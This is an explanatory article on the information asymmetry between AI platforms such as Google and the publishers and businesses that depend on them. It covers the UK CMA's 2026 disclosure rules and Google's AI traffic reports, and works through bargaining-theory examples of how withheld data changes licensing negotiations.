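# Information asymmetry between AI platforms and dependent businesses, and the disclosure rules meant to correct it

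## AI platforms, the businesses that depend on them, and what each side can see

An AI platform is a company whose AI search, assistant or model other businesses need to reach customers or run their products. Google and OpenAI are examples. Google places AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above ordinary search results and runs a conversational search called AI Mode. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, an assistant that answers questions and carries advertisements, and supplies models that run inside other firms' software. A dependent business is a publisher, merchant, advertiser or software firm that would lose much of its trade if a platform cut it off.

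Every question, answer, link and payment passes through the platform's computers, and the business gets whatever part of that record the platform chooses to pass on. Economists use the term *private information* for facts that one side of a deal knows and the other cannot check, and *information asymmetry* for cases where one side holds most of those facts. Without the full record, the business still has to decide whether to let an AI system use its pages, what price to ask and whether to leave. The usual proposed remedy is a disclosure mandate, a legal duty to give specified information to businesses, a regulator, rivals or the public. Much of the public evidence on what businesses can see comes from one such mandate, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explained the new duties it was placing on Google's search business.

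### Four kinds of dependence

A website depends on an AI platform when its pages feed AI answers. In traditional web search, a site let the search engine copy its pages in return for visitors, who saw advertisements or took out subscriptions. An AI summary can answer the question without a visit to the site. Stephen Cousins reported in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* in June 2026 that around a fifth of media leaders told the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism they expect to lose more than 75% of their search traffic over the next few years. This is a forecast by worried people, but it gives an idea of how much of their trade they think Google controls.

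A software firm depends on a platform when it builds its product on the platform's model. The product sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). For example, a firm that sells a contract-reading tool to lawyers may send each contract to a model, receive an analysis, and pay by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. If the model gets worse, so does the tool, and the lawyers blame the firm that sold it to them.

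Merchants and advertisers depend on an AI assistant when customers ask it what to buy. They upload product lists or bid for advertising space, and the assistant mentions a handful of products out of thousands. By late August 2026, ChatGPT's advertising service also offered automated bidding, which lets the platform's software set the price of each ad showing.

Finally, a developer may list its service in an assistant's app directory so that people can use it from inside a conversation. Someone planning a trip might pick a hotel-booking app from the directory, or the assistant might use the app without being asked. The directory resembles a phone's app store, except that the model often decides whether an app gets used.

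One firm can have several of these relationships at once. The CMA treats anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher. Respondents to its consultation included Trainline, which sells rail tickets, and Skyscanner, which compares flights. Both have pages that can feed AI answers and sell services that an assistant could recommend or replace.

### How Google makes an AI answer, and who records each step

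Google's guidance uses the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds, a question a gardening website might answer.

Google's crawler, a program that requests and copies web pages, visits a site long before anyone asks a question. Both Google and the site have a record of the visit. The site's server log contains the time, the page and the crawler's name, but not the purpose, because the same visit serves ordinary results and AI answers. According to *AI features and your website*, Google's guide for site owners, any page that can appear in ordinary search with a snippet of preview text can also appear as a link in an AI answer, with no further technical requirements. Publishers asked the CMA to make Google report how often it crawls their pages and why. Many also wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, which would have let publishers tell the two apart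 in their own logs. The CMA judged the extra data unnecessary.

Then somebody types the question. Google's model writes several related searches of its own, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, one might look for the best herbicides, another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals, a third for ways to prevent them. As the trade site PPC Land describes it, Google's Gemini models then write the summary from pages in Google's index, its stored copy of the web. The general name for this is grounding: fetching web pages or other sources when a user asks a question, and basing the AI answer on them. Google can log the question, the extra searches and the pages they turned up. The gardening site logs nothing, since the text came out of Google's index and the site's own server received no request. (Some other assistants fetch the live page at this point. The site then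 has a line in its log, though no way to tell whether the answer used the page.)

Google says its models look for further supporting pages while they are writing a response, so a link may lead to a page that backs up the answer rather than one the model worked from. It may be that nobody knows how much a given site contributed to the text. The CMA's draft rule would have tied attribution, the naming and linking of sources, to whether a source made a "significant contribution" to the response. Google objected that this is inherently difficult to determine, and the CMA removed the phrase, citing its ambiguity and the technical problem. A disclosure mandate can make a platform hand over what it knows, or perhaps work out an estimate, but some of the facts that businesses most want are not recorded.

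When Google shows an AI answer with a link to a gardening site, it counts an impression, meaning one showing of a link. The site's owner sees the data later, in processed form, through Search Console, Google's free reporting tool for website owners. Under the rules in Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, two links to the same site in one AI feature count as one impression in the site's total, but the table of individual pages counts each page. Tables stop at 1,000 rows, which is too few for a newspaper with a large archive unless it filters by section. Google leaves out features it is still testing in Search Labs.

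If the person clicks, Google logs a click and the site logs a visit. The site can usually tell that the visitor came from Google, but the visit has no referral label, a mark identifying the feature that sent the visitor. A visitor from an AI answer therefore looks like one from an ordinary result. After the click, the site can see whether the visitor read to the end, subscribed or bought something. Google mostly cannot, unless the site runs Google's measurement or advertising code.

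If the person reads the summary and leaves, only Google has a record of the session. Nobody has a record of the visit the person would have made to the gardening site if there had been no summary. Google could estimate such lost visits well by hiding summaries from a random share of searches and comparing visits with and without them. A site has to estimate them from outside, with cruder methods.

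The amount of search data Google shares with website owners has changed quickly. In June 2025 it confirmed that Search Console's totals included clicks and impressions from AI Mode but did not show them separately, which PPC Land said made them nearly impossible to isolate. Two months later Google's head of search, Reid (2025), defended the company's record on traffic in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, using aggregate figures that no site owner could test against their own pages. Google released its first separate report on AI features on 3 June 2026. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), the report covered impressions by page, country, device and date, but not clicks, and was available only to a subset of websites. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console AI performance reports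 and Search generative AI control*, Google began extending it to all websites at the end of August, along with an opt-out control that lets them keep their content out of AI features.

On 1 December 2026, Google began showing site owners in Search Console how many clicks they got from its AI features, along with the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by impressions. It also announced that it would show them what people had searched for, but only in groups by topic. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that many searches are unique, so it could not show them individually and keep to its privacy standards. Google also said that half of the sites with daily impressions in AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall, but the other half could be doing worse or no better.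 In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) used the figures, which had not been available before, to check this claim on a number of websites, and found that it did not hold for most of them. AI impressions had risen on every site, while click-through rates had fallen on most. He warns that his sites are not a representative sample, so his results do not refute Google's claim.

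### The same gap in the other relations

Knowledge is divided similarly in all four relations, though search is the best-documented case. The second column of the table lists what passes through the platform's systems and so can be logged. Platforms do not keep all of it, and some promise business customers that they will delete it.

| Relation | What the platform can log | What the business sees | Why the two differ |
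|---|---|---|---|
| Website whose pages feed AI answers | Questions, the model's own extra searches, pages retrieved, links shown, clicks, sessions that end without a click | Crawler visits, dashboard totals of impressions and clicks, what visitors do after they arrive | The platform works from its stored copy, so no request need reach the site until somebody clicks |
| Software firm building on a model through an API | Every request and response, the model version and settings, all tokens processed, the load on its machines, other customers' use | Its own requests, the text that comes back, response times, the token counts that the provider reports | The model runs on the provider's computers, and the returned text carries no proof of which model wrote it or how much work that took |
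| Merchant or advertiser reached through an assistant | The shopper's conversation, products considered and passed over, order of display, rival bids, clicks | Its own bids and spending, dashboard totals, orders in its own shop | The assistant compares products inside the conversation, before any shopper reaches the merchant |
| Developer listed in an app directory | Directory searches and listing views, conversations in which the app might have helped, calls to rival apps | Requests that reach its server, the details that the assistant passes along, accounts that users connect | The model chooses inside the platform, and only the chosen app's server receives a request |

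Merchants have lagged behind publishers in the data they get. Google has been adding AI search data to Merchant Center, where shops upload their product listings, but clicks and individual queries were still missing in July 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Search Data Is Growing, But The Gaps Remain*). App developers are worse off in one way, because a website owner can at least search Google and look at the results, whereas a conversation in which an assistant didn't choose an app leaves no public trace.

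The last column of the table explains why the business cannot observe these things for itself, but not why the platform does not report them. Sometimes there is a good reason: a search that only one person has ever typed may identify that person, and a shopper's conversation may contain things that no merchant should read. Sometimes the omission is little more than a choice about what to put in a dashboard. For well over a year, Google could have listed clicks from AI features separately, as it now does. When a platform gives a technical reason for not reporting data, it is worth asking whether the data does not exist, would compromise users' privacy, or would be costly or inconvenient to report.

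### What exactly is missing

The missing facts fall into four kinds, which do different things to a negotiation and call for different rules.

When setting a price, a business would most like to know how much the platform gains from it. For the gardening site, this means knowing what Google would lose if the site withdrew its pages, or if every gardening site did. The loss depends on how often Google uses the pages to ground answers, how much advertising it sells around those answers, and how many people would go to a rival if the answers got worse. Some publishers asked the CMA to make Google report whether a query carried advertising, but the CMA decided against requiring such indicators. Even full figures might disappoint an individual publisher, because Google can gain almost nothing from one replaceable site while gaining a lot from all of them together.

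A business's fallback, which economists also call its outside option, is what it would get without a deal. A website's fallback is the traffic it would receive after withdrawing from AI features. The website may not know this figure, because it depends on how Google's users would behave. December's click data helps only in part. As Wilson-Beales points out, the clicks a site now gets from AI features are the traffic it puts at risk by opting out, which differs from the traffic it would lose. Some of those readers would come through ordinary results instead, and others whom the summaries had kept away might return. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that, before the data existed, one site opted out to see what happened and put the AI features' share of its clicks at about 21%.

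Another kind of information is the quantity and quality of what the platform delivers, meaning impressions, clicks, the value of the visitors and the accuracy of the source links. For a software firm, it includes whether the model that answered is the one the firm paid for, and whether the bill counts tokens the firm never sees. Publishers and Google disagreed most about this kind of information before the CMA. The publishers' most frequent request was for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because people use the two differently and they send different amounts of traffic. Google replied that users move between them in one continuous search, so separate counts would misrepresent what people do and fluctuate too much to compare over time. Google may be right that the separate figures would be noisy, but that is a weaker reason to withhold them than it looks, because publishers could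 add them together themselves if they wanted a steadier total. The CMA nevertheless found the combined figures good enough for a publisher deciding whether to opt out.

Google argued that publishers could already judge the value of their visitors from Search Console and their own analytics. The CMA disagreed and chose referral labels over a quality score from Google, partly because publishers would trust their own assessment more than Google's.

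The remaining kind of information is the platform's plans for which features to launch, how to rank and price, when to retire models, and whether to compete with the businesses it serves. On 19 May 2026, two weeks before the CMA published its final decision, Google announced that it would feature AI more prominently in Search and build AI agents into it. The CMA responded that it would monitor the changes. A publisher that had spent the spring commissioning guides for search readers had no such monitoring powers. Plans are also the hardest kind of information to require platforms to disclose, because rivals would learn them along with dependent businesses, and a platform can change its mind in good faith the week after disclosing them.

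A single figure can belong to more than one kind of information. A click count, for example, measures delivery and also helps in working out the fallback. The kinds still have to be kept separate, because a platform can disclose a lot about one and nothing about the others. Since 2025 Google has disclosed a good deal about delivery and almost nothing about its own gain.

### Information and accountability

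Even if a mandate closed all these gaps, the platform might still not be accountable for how it treats the business. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor must answer to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition suits this problem too.

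Disclosure can help explain a platform's decisions, but it doesn't always do so well. A table of impressions doesn't show a publisher why Google summarised its article at such length or placed the link where few people look. It also doesn't give the publisher a right to an answer. Google invites site owners to send feedback on the AI report, but its help page warns that it generally cannot act on individual submissions. Some publishers asked the CMA for a formal complaints process so that they could demand a correction when an AI answer misattributed their work. The CMA thought this more onerous than necessary, because Google might have to deal with complaints from a material fraction of the several billion websites in its index.

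Publishers have even fewer ways to impose consequences on Google. Their one sanction is to withdraw their content, and the threat works only if the publisher can afford to carry it out and Google would notice. A regulator such as the CMA is in a stronger position because it can demand evidence from Google and open an investigation, so it matters whether a mandate sends information only to businesses or also to someone with the power to act on it.

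Accountability requires information, but information alone is not enough. A forum that lacks the facts asks poor questions, and any consequences it bases on guesswork are unjust. People who agree on this still disagree about whether the law should compel disclosure.

### Three views on compulsory disclosure

Supporters of mandates hold that a platform profits from its customers' ignorance and will not give up that advantage voluntarily. The CMA found that publishers need to understand the value of the traffic they get from AI features to make a real choice about taking part, and that Google's existing information was not enough for this. The timing of Google's disclosures gives the supporters' view some support. In 2025, Google included AI Mode in its totals without reporting it separately. The CMA proposed its rule in January 2026, and Google released its first separate AI report on the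 day of the final decision in June. Google added clicks in December, as the six months that the CMA had allowed for most of the duties ended.

Others expect markets and contracts to supply whatever information is worth providing. A platform needs good content, good apps and willing advertisers, so it has reason to show its partners what they gain, and a partner with something valuable to sell can write reporting into the contract. Microsoft's Bing has reported to site owners since February 2026 how often its AI features cite them, although the CMA's rule does not apply to Microsoft. Google released its reports worldwide, although the British duties concern only answers shown to users in the UK. People who take this view also see drawbacks in compulsory disclosure. Google told the CMA that a rule binding it alone would force it to reveal methods that its competitors could keep secret, and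 that some of the information would mainly help people trying to game its systems. The two camps disagree about how much a platform would disclose if no regulator were watching. The British timeline cannot settle this, because by 2026 regulators in several countries were watching Google.

A third group thinks better figures do little for a business that cannot leave a platform, except let it measure its losses more exactly. Several respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent, and people so reliant on them, that publishers may feel unable to opt out whatever the data show. Some asked the regulator to move straight on to fair terms, including payment. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued in their response that the EU's 2019 copyright directive gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their content or charge for it, but that Google's greater bargaining power undermined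 that right. The CMA replied that its rule would help to correct the imbalance, and that it would bring forward further measures on a fair exchange of value if necessary.

Much of this last disagreement depends on how many businesses are unable to leave their platform. A business that could leave but does not know what leaving would cost may decide differently if it has a reliable estimate of how it would fare without the platform, and the platform may then change its offer. The estimate alone changes nothing for a business that already knows it cannot leave.

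## Working out how missing information changes a negotiation

The value of a reliable figure to a publisher depends on who can name a price, who can walk away, and what each side would lose by doing so. Bargaining theory can be used to work this out, and one small example shows most of the method.

An AI platform wants a licence to use a publisher's gardening guides in its answers. Licensing would cost the publisher 10 (in thousands of pounds a year, say) because some readers would stop visiting its site. The guides are worth 100 to the platform if its answers draw on them heavily and 20 if they are one source among many. The platform knows which from its logs, but the publisher knows only that the higher value has probability *q*. Both sides know everything else, including the cost and the two possible values.

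### Naming a price without knowing the value

Suppose the publisher names a price that the platform can only accept or refuse. The platform will pay 20 whatever the guides are worth to it, which leaves the publisher 10 after its cost. It will pay 100 only if they are worth 100 to it, which leaves the publisher 90 with probability *q*, or 90*q* on average. A price in between loses the same deals as 100 and brings in less. So the publisher should ask for 100 if 90*q* is more than 10, that is, if *q* is above 1/9, and for 20 otherwise.

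If a disclosure mandate makes the platform reveal the value first, the publisher asks for exactly that value. The table gives the average results at two levels of *q*.

| Probability that the guides are worth 100 | Does the publisher know the value? | Price it asks | Publisher's gain | Platform's gain | Lost in failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Yes | 20 or 100 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
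| 0.5 | No | 100 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 20 or 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When the chance that the guides are worth 100 is 0.1, disclosure moves an average of 8 from the platform to the publisher and creates no new value. Without disclosure, the platform gets guides worth 100 for 20 one time in ten. Economists call this gain an information rent, the extra that one side makes only because the other doesn't know what it knows. When the chance is 0.5, the platform earns no rent even without disclosure, because the publisher already asks for the full 100. Half the deals fail at that price, and disclosure rescues them, each worth 10 to the two sides together.

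The reason for a disclosure mandate depends on how missing information affects negotiations. If publishers are signing cheap licences for content that turns out to be valuable, a mandate redistributes money from platforms to publishers, but if they are holding out for prices that platforms refuse, it creates value by allowing deals that would otherwise fail. A regulator can get an idea of which is happening by looking at whether negotiations tend to end in low fees or in no deal.

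For the publisher, knowing the value is worth 80*q* when *q* is below 1/9 and 10(1 − *q*) when it is above. The benefit peaks at almost 9, where the publisher is indifferent between the two asking prices, and falls towards zero as the publisher becomes certain of the value. Small publishers probably know the least about the value of their content. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, a 2026 paper on charging AI crawlers for access, notes that lump-sum licences price an archive as a whole, with valuable technical documentation and commodity news at the same rate. It adds that a broker acting for thousands of small publishers would have no market signal to guide it.

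Disclosing rough figures can give publishers most of the benefit of exact ones, but it can also make some deals fail. Suppose the chance that the guides are worth 100 is again 0.1, and the platform has to reveal only whether they are among the top fifth of its sources. Half of that top fifth are worth 100, and none of the rest are. A publisher in the top fifth now asks for 100 and makes 45 on average, while the others ask for 20 and make 10. The average across all publishers is 17, close to the 18 that full disclosure would give, and the platform's rent is gone. But no deals failed without disclosure, and now they fail for the half of the top fifth whose guides are worth less than 100, an average loss of 1 across all publishers.

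### Sticking to the price

The publisher's 45 depends on walking away if the platform refuses to pay 100. That is hard to do, because after a refusal the publisher can tell that the guides are worth only 20, and it can still make 10 by cutting the price. A platform that expects the price cut will refuse to pay 100 even when the guides are worth it.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) surveys the theory of repeated offers. In its two-value case, a seller makes a series of falling offers to a buyer whose value for the good is either high or low. A high-value buyer accepts early only if the saving from waiting is too small to be worth the delay. The faster offers can follow one another, the closer the opening price falls to the lowest value the buyer might have. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist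 selling a durable good loses its power if it can revise its price often.

If *q* is 0.5 and each round of delay reduces what both sides stand to gain by 1%, the survey's formulas give six offers, falling from about 24 to 20. The publisher makes about 11, compared with 45 if it could hold to a firm price. Disclosure would raise the 11 to 50, and nearly all of the increase would come from the platform. So a rule that only saves a few lost deals for a publisher with a firm price list may be worth several times as much to one that always ends up giving a discount.

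The erosion is worst when the publisher can offer only a price. *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2024), a preliminary draft, lets each side propose anything it likes, such as a menu of licences or a procedure for settling the price. Its two players bargain over a good that neither yet owns, and each has two possible values for it. Each player gets at least its chance of making the offer, multiplied by what it would earn if it owned the good and could name one final price. By that reckoning, a publisher that makes all the offers and can propose a well-designed menu need not fall from 45 to 11.

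### When the platform makes the offer

If the platform makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer instead, it offers 10, or a penny more, because it knows that licensing costs the publisher 10. The publisher accepts because refusing would leave it no better off. It gains nothing whether the guides are worth 100 or 20. Learning that they are worth 100 doesn't help, because the offer is still 10 and refusing still leaves the publisher with nothing. Disclosure can't prevent failed deals either, because no deals fail. Ausubel and colleagues report that the result also holds with repeated offers, as long as the side with the private information makes all of them. That side pays the other side's cost and no more.

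This result suggests that ignorance may not be the publisher's main problem. A publisher could know everything about the advertising Google sells around its guides and still get 10 if it can only accept or reject Google's terms.

Real negotiations are rarely so one-sided, and a simple way to model a more balanced one is to choose at random who makes the single offer. If each side is equally likely to make it, disclosure is worth 4 to the publisher when *q* is 0.1 and 2.5 when *q* is 0.5, half its value when the publisher always makes the offer. If the publisher has only a one-in-ten chance of making the offer, these values fall to 0.8 and 0.5.

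Many models of AI licensing leave out hidden information. *Market Design for AI* (2026), for example, has an intermediary bargain with an AI firm on behalf of all creators. The paper uses the Nash bargaining solution, in which each side gets its fallback plus a share of the joint gain that represents its bargaining power. With equal power, the publisher of the gardening guides would net 45 if the guides are worth 100 and 5 if they are worth 20. It gets the same on average from the coin toss once the value is public. Estimating licence fees this way therefore assumes that the disclosure has already happened. At *q* = 0.1, the estimate would put the publisher's average gain at 9, but a publisher that doesn't know the value would make 5.

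### When the platform knows what leaving would do

In the next case, the publisher doesn't know how opting out of the platform's AI answers would affect it. The platform already uses the publisher's guides in those answers without paying. With probability 0.6, opting out would cost the publisher 30, because it would lose the visitors who come through AI answers. With probability 0.4, it would gain 30, because readers who had been satisfied by the answers would return to its site. The platform has run experiments and knows which would happen.

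The publisher doesn't know whether leaving would gain it 30 or lose it 30, so it takes the average, weighted by probability: 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 30 = −6. Because leaving looks like a loss, the publisher stays, and the platform has no reason to pay it anything.

If the publisher learns the truth, it still stays unpaid in the bad case. In the good case it now knows that it can make 30 by leaving, so it can demand at least 30 to stay. If the guides are worth more than that to the platform, the platform pays; if not, the publisher leaves and makes 30. Averaged over both cases, the information is worth 12 to the publisher. Disclosure helps the publisher here even though the platform makes the offers, because learning about its own fallback sometimes makes refusing more attractive. Learning what the guides were worth to the platform did not.

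Knowing the cost of opting out helps the publisher only if there is some chance that leaving is the better choice. If opting out would cost it either 30 or 10, it stays in both cases, so the exact number makes no difference to its choice. This example illustrates the argument of the CMA's respondents who doubted that publishers could afford to opt out. A threat to leave does not strengthen the publisher's position if leaving would hurt it more than staying. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, recall the general version, the outside option principle, which holds that options a bargainer would not really take do not affect the outcome.

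Van Damme and Lang study two people who know everything about each other except how bad failing to agree would be for each of them. Both know that some agreement would be better than none. Under the paper's main conditions, if each person's fallback is private, no procedure that always ends in an efficient agreement can give a person better terms for having a better fallback. Negotiation handbooks advise people to improve their fallback to get better terms, and in this case that advice fails. Anyone can claim to have a better fallback, so a procedure that rewarded the claim would encourage false ones, and it could deter them only by letting some deals fail.

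This means that a publisher's private guess about what would happen after opting out helps it little in a negotiation, even if the guess is right. A figure helps much more if both sides can see it and each knows the other can. If the platform produced the figure, it can hardly claim to doubt it.

### Why the publisher learns little from the platform's offers

A publisher might hope to work out what the platform knows from its offers. If the platform is willing to pay, perhaps the guides matter to it.

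The platform can see this too. Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, described the dilemma of someone who holds private information and also sets the terms. To conceal the information, that person must choose terms that don't depend on it, but the information may affect which terms they prefer. In the licensing example, the platform loses nothing by concealing its information, because it offers 10 whatever the guides are worth. Mylovanov and Tröger, in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, showed that something similar holds much more widely. When each side's information concerns only its own value, and money can change hands, the informed side can get the contract it would have chosen before learning anything.

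The opt-out example is more complicated because what the platform knows matters to the publisher. If the odds are reversed, opting out would gain the publisher 30 with probability 0.6 and cost it 30 with probability 0.4. The publisher now expects to gain 6 by leaving, so the platform has to pay 6 to keep it, whether or not the publisher would do better outside. If the platform paid only publishers that would do better outside, any publisher offered payment would know it was one of them and would ask for 30.

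Suppose a publisher that usually gets 6 is offered 15. Most likely, the platform knows the publisher would do well on its own and wants to settle before the publisher finds out, so the publisher should probably refuse 15 and hold out for 30. An unexpectedly low offer, such as 2, is less informative than it seems. It might mean that the publisher has no good alternative, but a platform with a lot to lose would also offer 2 if that were enough to make the publisher give up hope of a better deal.

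When the informed side makes an unexpected offer, it can look eager to settle and get worse terms as a result. Ausubel and colleagues call the conclusions drawn from such offers *adverse inferences*, and the fear of them keeps offers uniform. How people will interpret an unexpected offer is the least settled part of this theory. Standard definitions of equilibrium don't limit what someone may conclude from an offer that should never have occurred, and different assumptions about those conclusions lead to different outcomes.

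When the two sides take turns making offers, the informed side may prefer to say nothing useful. The survey describes Ausubel and Deneckere's Silence Theorem, which shows that, under some restrictions on how the parties behave, an informed buyer never makes a serious offer, because doing so would reveal that its value is high. Instead, it lets the seller keep making offers. The theorem holds when offers follow one another quickly enough, which in the survey's standard example, with interest at 10% a year, means less than 21 months apart. A platform that gives a noncommittal reply to every proposal may therefore be following a good bargaining strategy.

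The platform could sometimes prove what it knows if it wanted to. Talk won't do it, since a platform would claim that publishers lose by leaving whether or not they do. As Ausubel and colleagues point out, a signal works only if sending it costs less for a party with one kind of information than for a party with the other. A free trial month outside the AI features, with a guaranteed return, would be such a signal, because a platform that knew the publisher would prosper outside would be risking its guides. (Whether platforms have enough reason to volunteer information is a separate question.)

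### Deals that ignorance makes impossible

In the example with *q* at 0.5, deals failed because the publisher asked for too much. Any fixed price between 10 and 20 would have saved all of them, but would have given the platform most of the gain. In other negotiations, no fixed price can save every deal.

Suppose the publisher's cost of licensing its guides depends on how the platform uses them. Heavy use is worth 100 to the platform and costs the publisher 60 in lost readers. Light use is worth 20 and costs the publisher 10. Both deals are worth making, and both are equally likely, but the publisher doesn't know which use the platform plans. The platform would accept in both cases only if the price were 20 or less, which is below the publisher's average cost of 35. So the publisher asks for 100 and loses every light-use deal.

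The outcome is no better if the platform makes the offer. A light user would like to offer 10, but a heavy user would then offer 10 as well. A heavy user gains 40 from an accepted offer of 60 and would gain 90 from an accepted offer of 10, so the publisher can't accept 10 more than four times in nine without giving heavy users a reason to pose as light ones. Light users offering a fair price therefore fail to get a deal at least five times in nine, because they can't prove that they are light users. If usage were disclosed and verified, both deals would go through, and in this case the platform would be the one to gain.

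Samuelson (1984), in *Bargaining under asymmetric information*, and Roger Myerson both established the general result. In the version given by Ausubel and colleagues, the seller knows the quality of the goods, the buyer does not, and the goods are always worth more to the buyer. Every deal can go through only if the buyer's average value is at least as high as the value that the seller of the best goods puts on them. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the goods are worth one and a half times as much to the buyer as to the seller, no bargaining procedure can bring about any trade. For the gardening guides, the buyer is the informed side, so the condition is that the publisher's average cost must be no more than the platform's lowest value. The condition fails, because the average cost is 35 and the lowest value is 20.

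Publishers have private information too. A platform does not know how many subscribers a newspaper would lose by licensing its archive, and the newspaper has reason to exaggerate the number. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good, where the two values come from continuous, overlapping ranges. They proved that, without an outside subsidy, no voluntary bargaining procedure can ensure that the two trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, and only then.

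When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure completes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter, and it captures 84% of the possible gains. Getting the rest would take a subsidy of 1/6, which is as much as the whole average gain from trading. One simple way to reach the 84% is for both sides to submit sealed prices and split the difference if the buyer's is higher. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, had worked out how people would play it. The seller overstates their value and the buyer understates theirs, which prevents the deals with the smallest gains.

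Under the same even spread, the effect of a mandate that covers only the platform's side depends on who names the price. If the publisher names one price without knowing the platform's value, the two sides capture 75% of the possible gains. If the platform has to disclose that value, they capture all of them, because the publisher asks for exactly what the platform will pay whenever that covers the publisher's cost. If the platform names the price, they capture 75% with or without disclosure, because the platform still doesn't know the publisher's cost and bids low.

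The theorem has limits, one of which appears in the paper that proved it. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 makes every worthwhile trade happen. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade is also possible when people's demand for the good depends on their wealth and their preferences do not vary too much with their private information. Even where full efficiency is impossible, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can preserve at least half of the possible gains if the median buyer values the good more than the median seller does.

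It is hard to test whether missing information causes deals to fail, because researchers can't see the private information either. The best evidence in the survey comes from strikes. A union that doesn't know how much a firm can afford may find out by holding out, so strikes should be more common when unions are more uncertain. Joseph Tracy used the volatility of a firm's share price to measure this uncertainty, and found that American strikes were more frequent and longer where it was greater. Peter Kuhn and Wulong Gu found evidence that strikes become rarer when related negotiations have already revealed relevant information, which is encouraging for anyone who wants publishers to know about one another's deals. The evidence that missing information changes the terms of a deal is weaker. If a long strike convinces a union that the firm can't afford much, wages should fall as strikes get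 longer. One study found a fall of 3% per 100 days, but another found no significant effect.

### A buyer who gains by knowing less

More information never hurt the publisher in the pricing and opt-out examples, but *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) describes a setting in which more information does hurt.

The dependent party in this model is a buyer, such as a merchant buying an advertising campaign from an assistant. The campaign is worth either 100 or 20 to the merchant, with equal probability. It costs the platform nothing to run, and the platform sets the price without knowing which value applies. If the merchant knows the value, the platform charges 100, because selling half the time at 100 earns 50 on average, while selling every time at 20 earns only 20. The merchant gains nothing. If the merchant doesn't know which value applies, it values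 the campaign at the average, 60. The platform charges 60, and the merchant again gains nothing on average.

Suppose instead that the merchant can run a rough test that recognises two in three good campaigns and never mistakes a bad one for a good one. A third of the time, the merchant learns that the campaign is worth 100. The rest of the time, its best estimate is 40. The platform earns more by charging 40 and selling every time than by charging 100 and selling a third of the time. At a price of 40, the merchant gains 20 on average, and the platform earns less than it would from a fully informed merchant.

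Roesler and Szentes solved the general problem of which partial knowledge benefits a buyer most. When the buyer's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fully informed buyer faces a price of 0.5 and gains 0.125 on average. With the best partial knowledge, the price drops to about 0.2 and the gain rises to about 0.3. The buyer then always buys, sometimes paying more than the item turns out to be worth, so the knowledge helps only by lowering the seller's price.

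This is a real objection to some disclosure rules. If platforms had to tell every advertiser exactly what its campaigns earned, they might raise prices for those with the most to gain. But this requires the platform to set the price and to know how well informed its buyers are without knowing what the service is worth to each of them. These conditions fit a shop with posted prices better than an AI platform, which often has a better idea than the merchant of what a campaign is worth. Merchants would also have to remain uninformed. A follow-up paper, *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021), lets the buyer pay privately for information. As the cost of learning fell towards zero, the market settled on the outcome that was worst for both sides among those possible with free information.

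The danger is smaller for publishers selling content. In the examples, the platform already had the information they lacked, so the publishers' ignorance did not keep anything from the platform.

### A test for disclosure rules

These results suggest that disclosure changes the terms of a deal only if the business can make an offer, refuse, or go elsewhere. Anyone drafting a rule can check for this before deciding which data platforms must disclose.

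A publisher with the right to make an offer can profit from knowing how much the platform gains, as the publisher that could ask for 100 did. Publishers have begun to acquire that right. The pay-per-crawl paper describes tools from Cloudflare and Tollbit that let a site charge for each access, and reports that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has started to restrict AI crawlers under such arrangements. A site that posts a price would do better with some idea of what its pages are worth. Google's search crawler is harder to charge, because a site that blocked it would risk losing its place in ordinary search results too.

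Information about its own fallback is useful to a business only if it can refuse a deal. Google's opt-out control now lets publishers refuse without giving up ordinary search. An estimate of what opting out would do is therefore useful to publishers that might gain by it, but not to those that would lose whatever the estimate was. A rule-maker could ask in advance what share of publishers might gain. If that share is close to zero, better estimates will not change many contracts.

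Being able to go elsewhere can help a business even if the platform makes every offer. In the guides example with *q* at 0.1, suppose a rival assistant would pay 40 for an exclusive licence to heavily used guides and nothing for others. If the rival can't tell which guides are heavily used, they are worth 4 to it on average, which is less than the publisher's cost, so it makes no bid. Once the usage figures are public, the rival bids 40 for heavily used guides, and the first platform has to match it. The publisher then gains 30 one time in ten, or 3 on average, instead of nothing. This works only if the rival can see the figures or can trust the publisher's copy of them.

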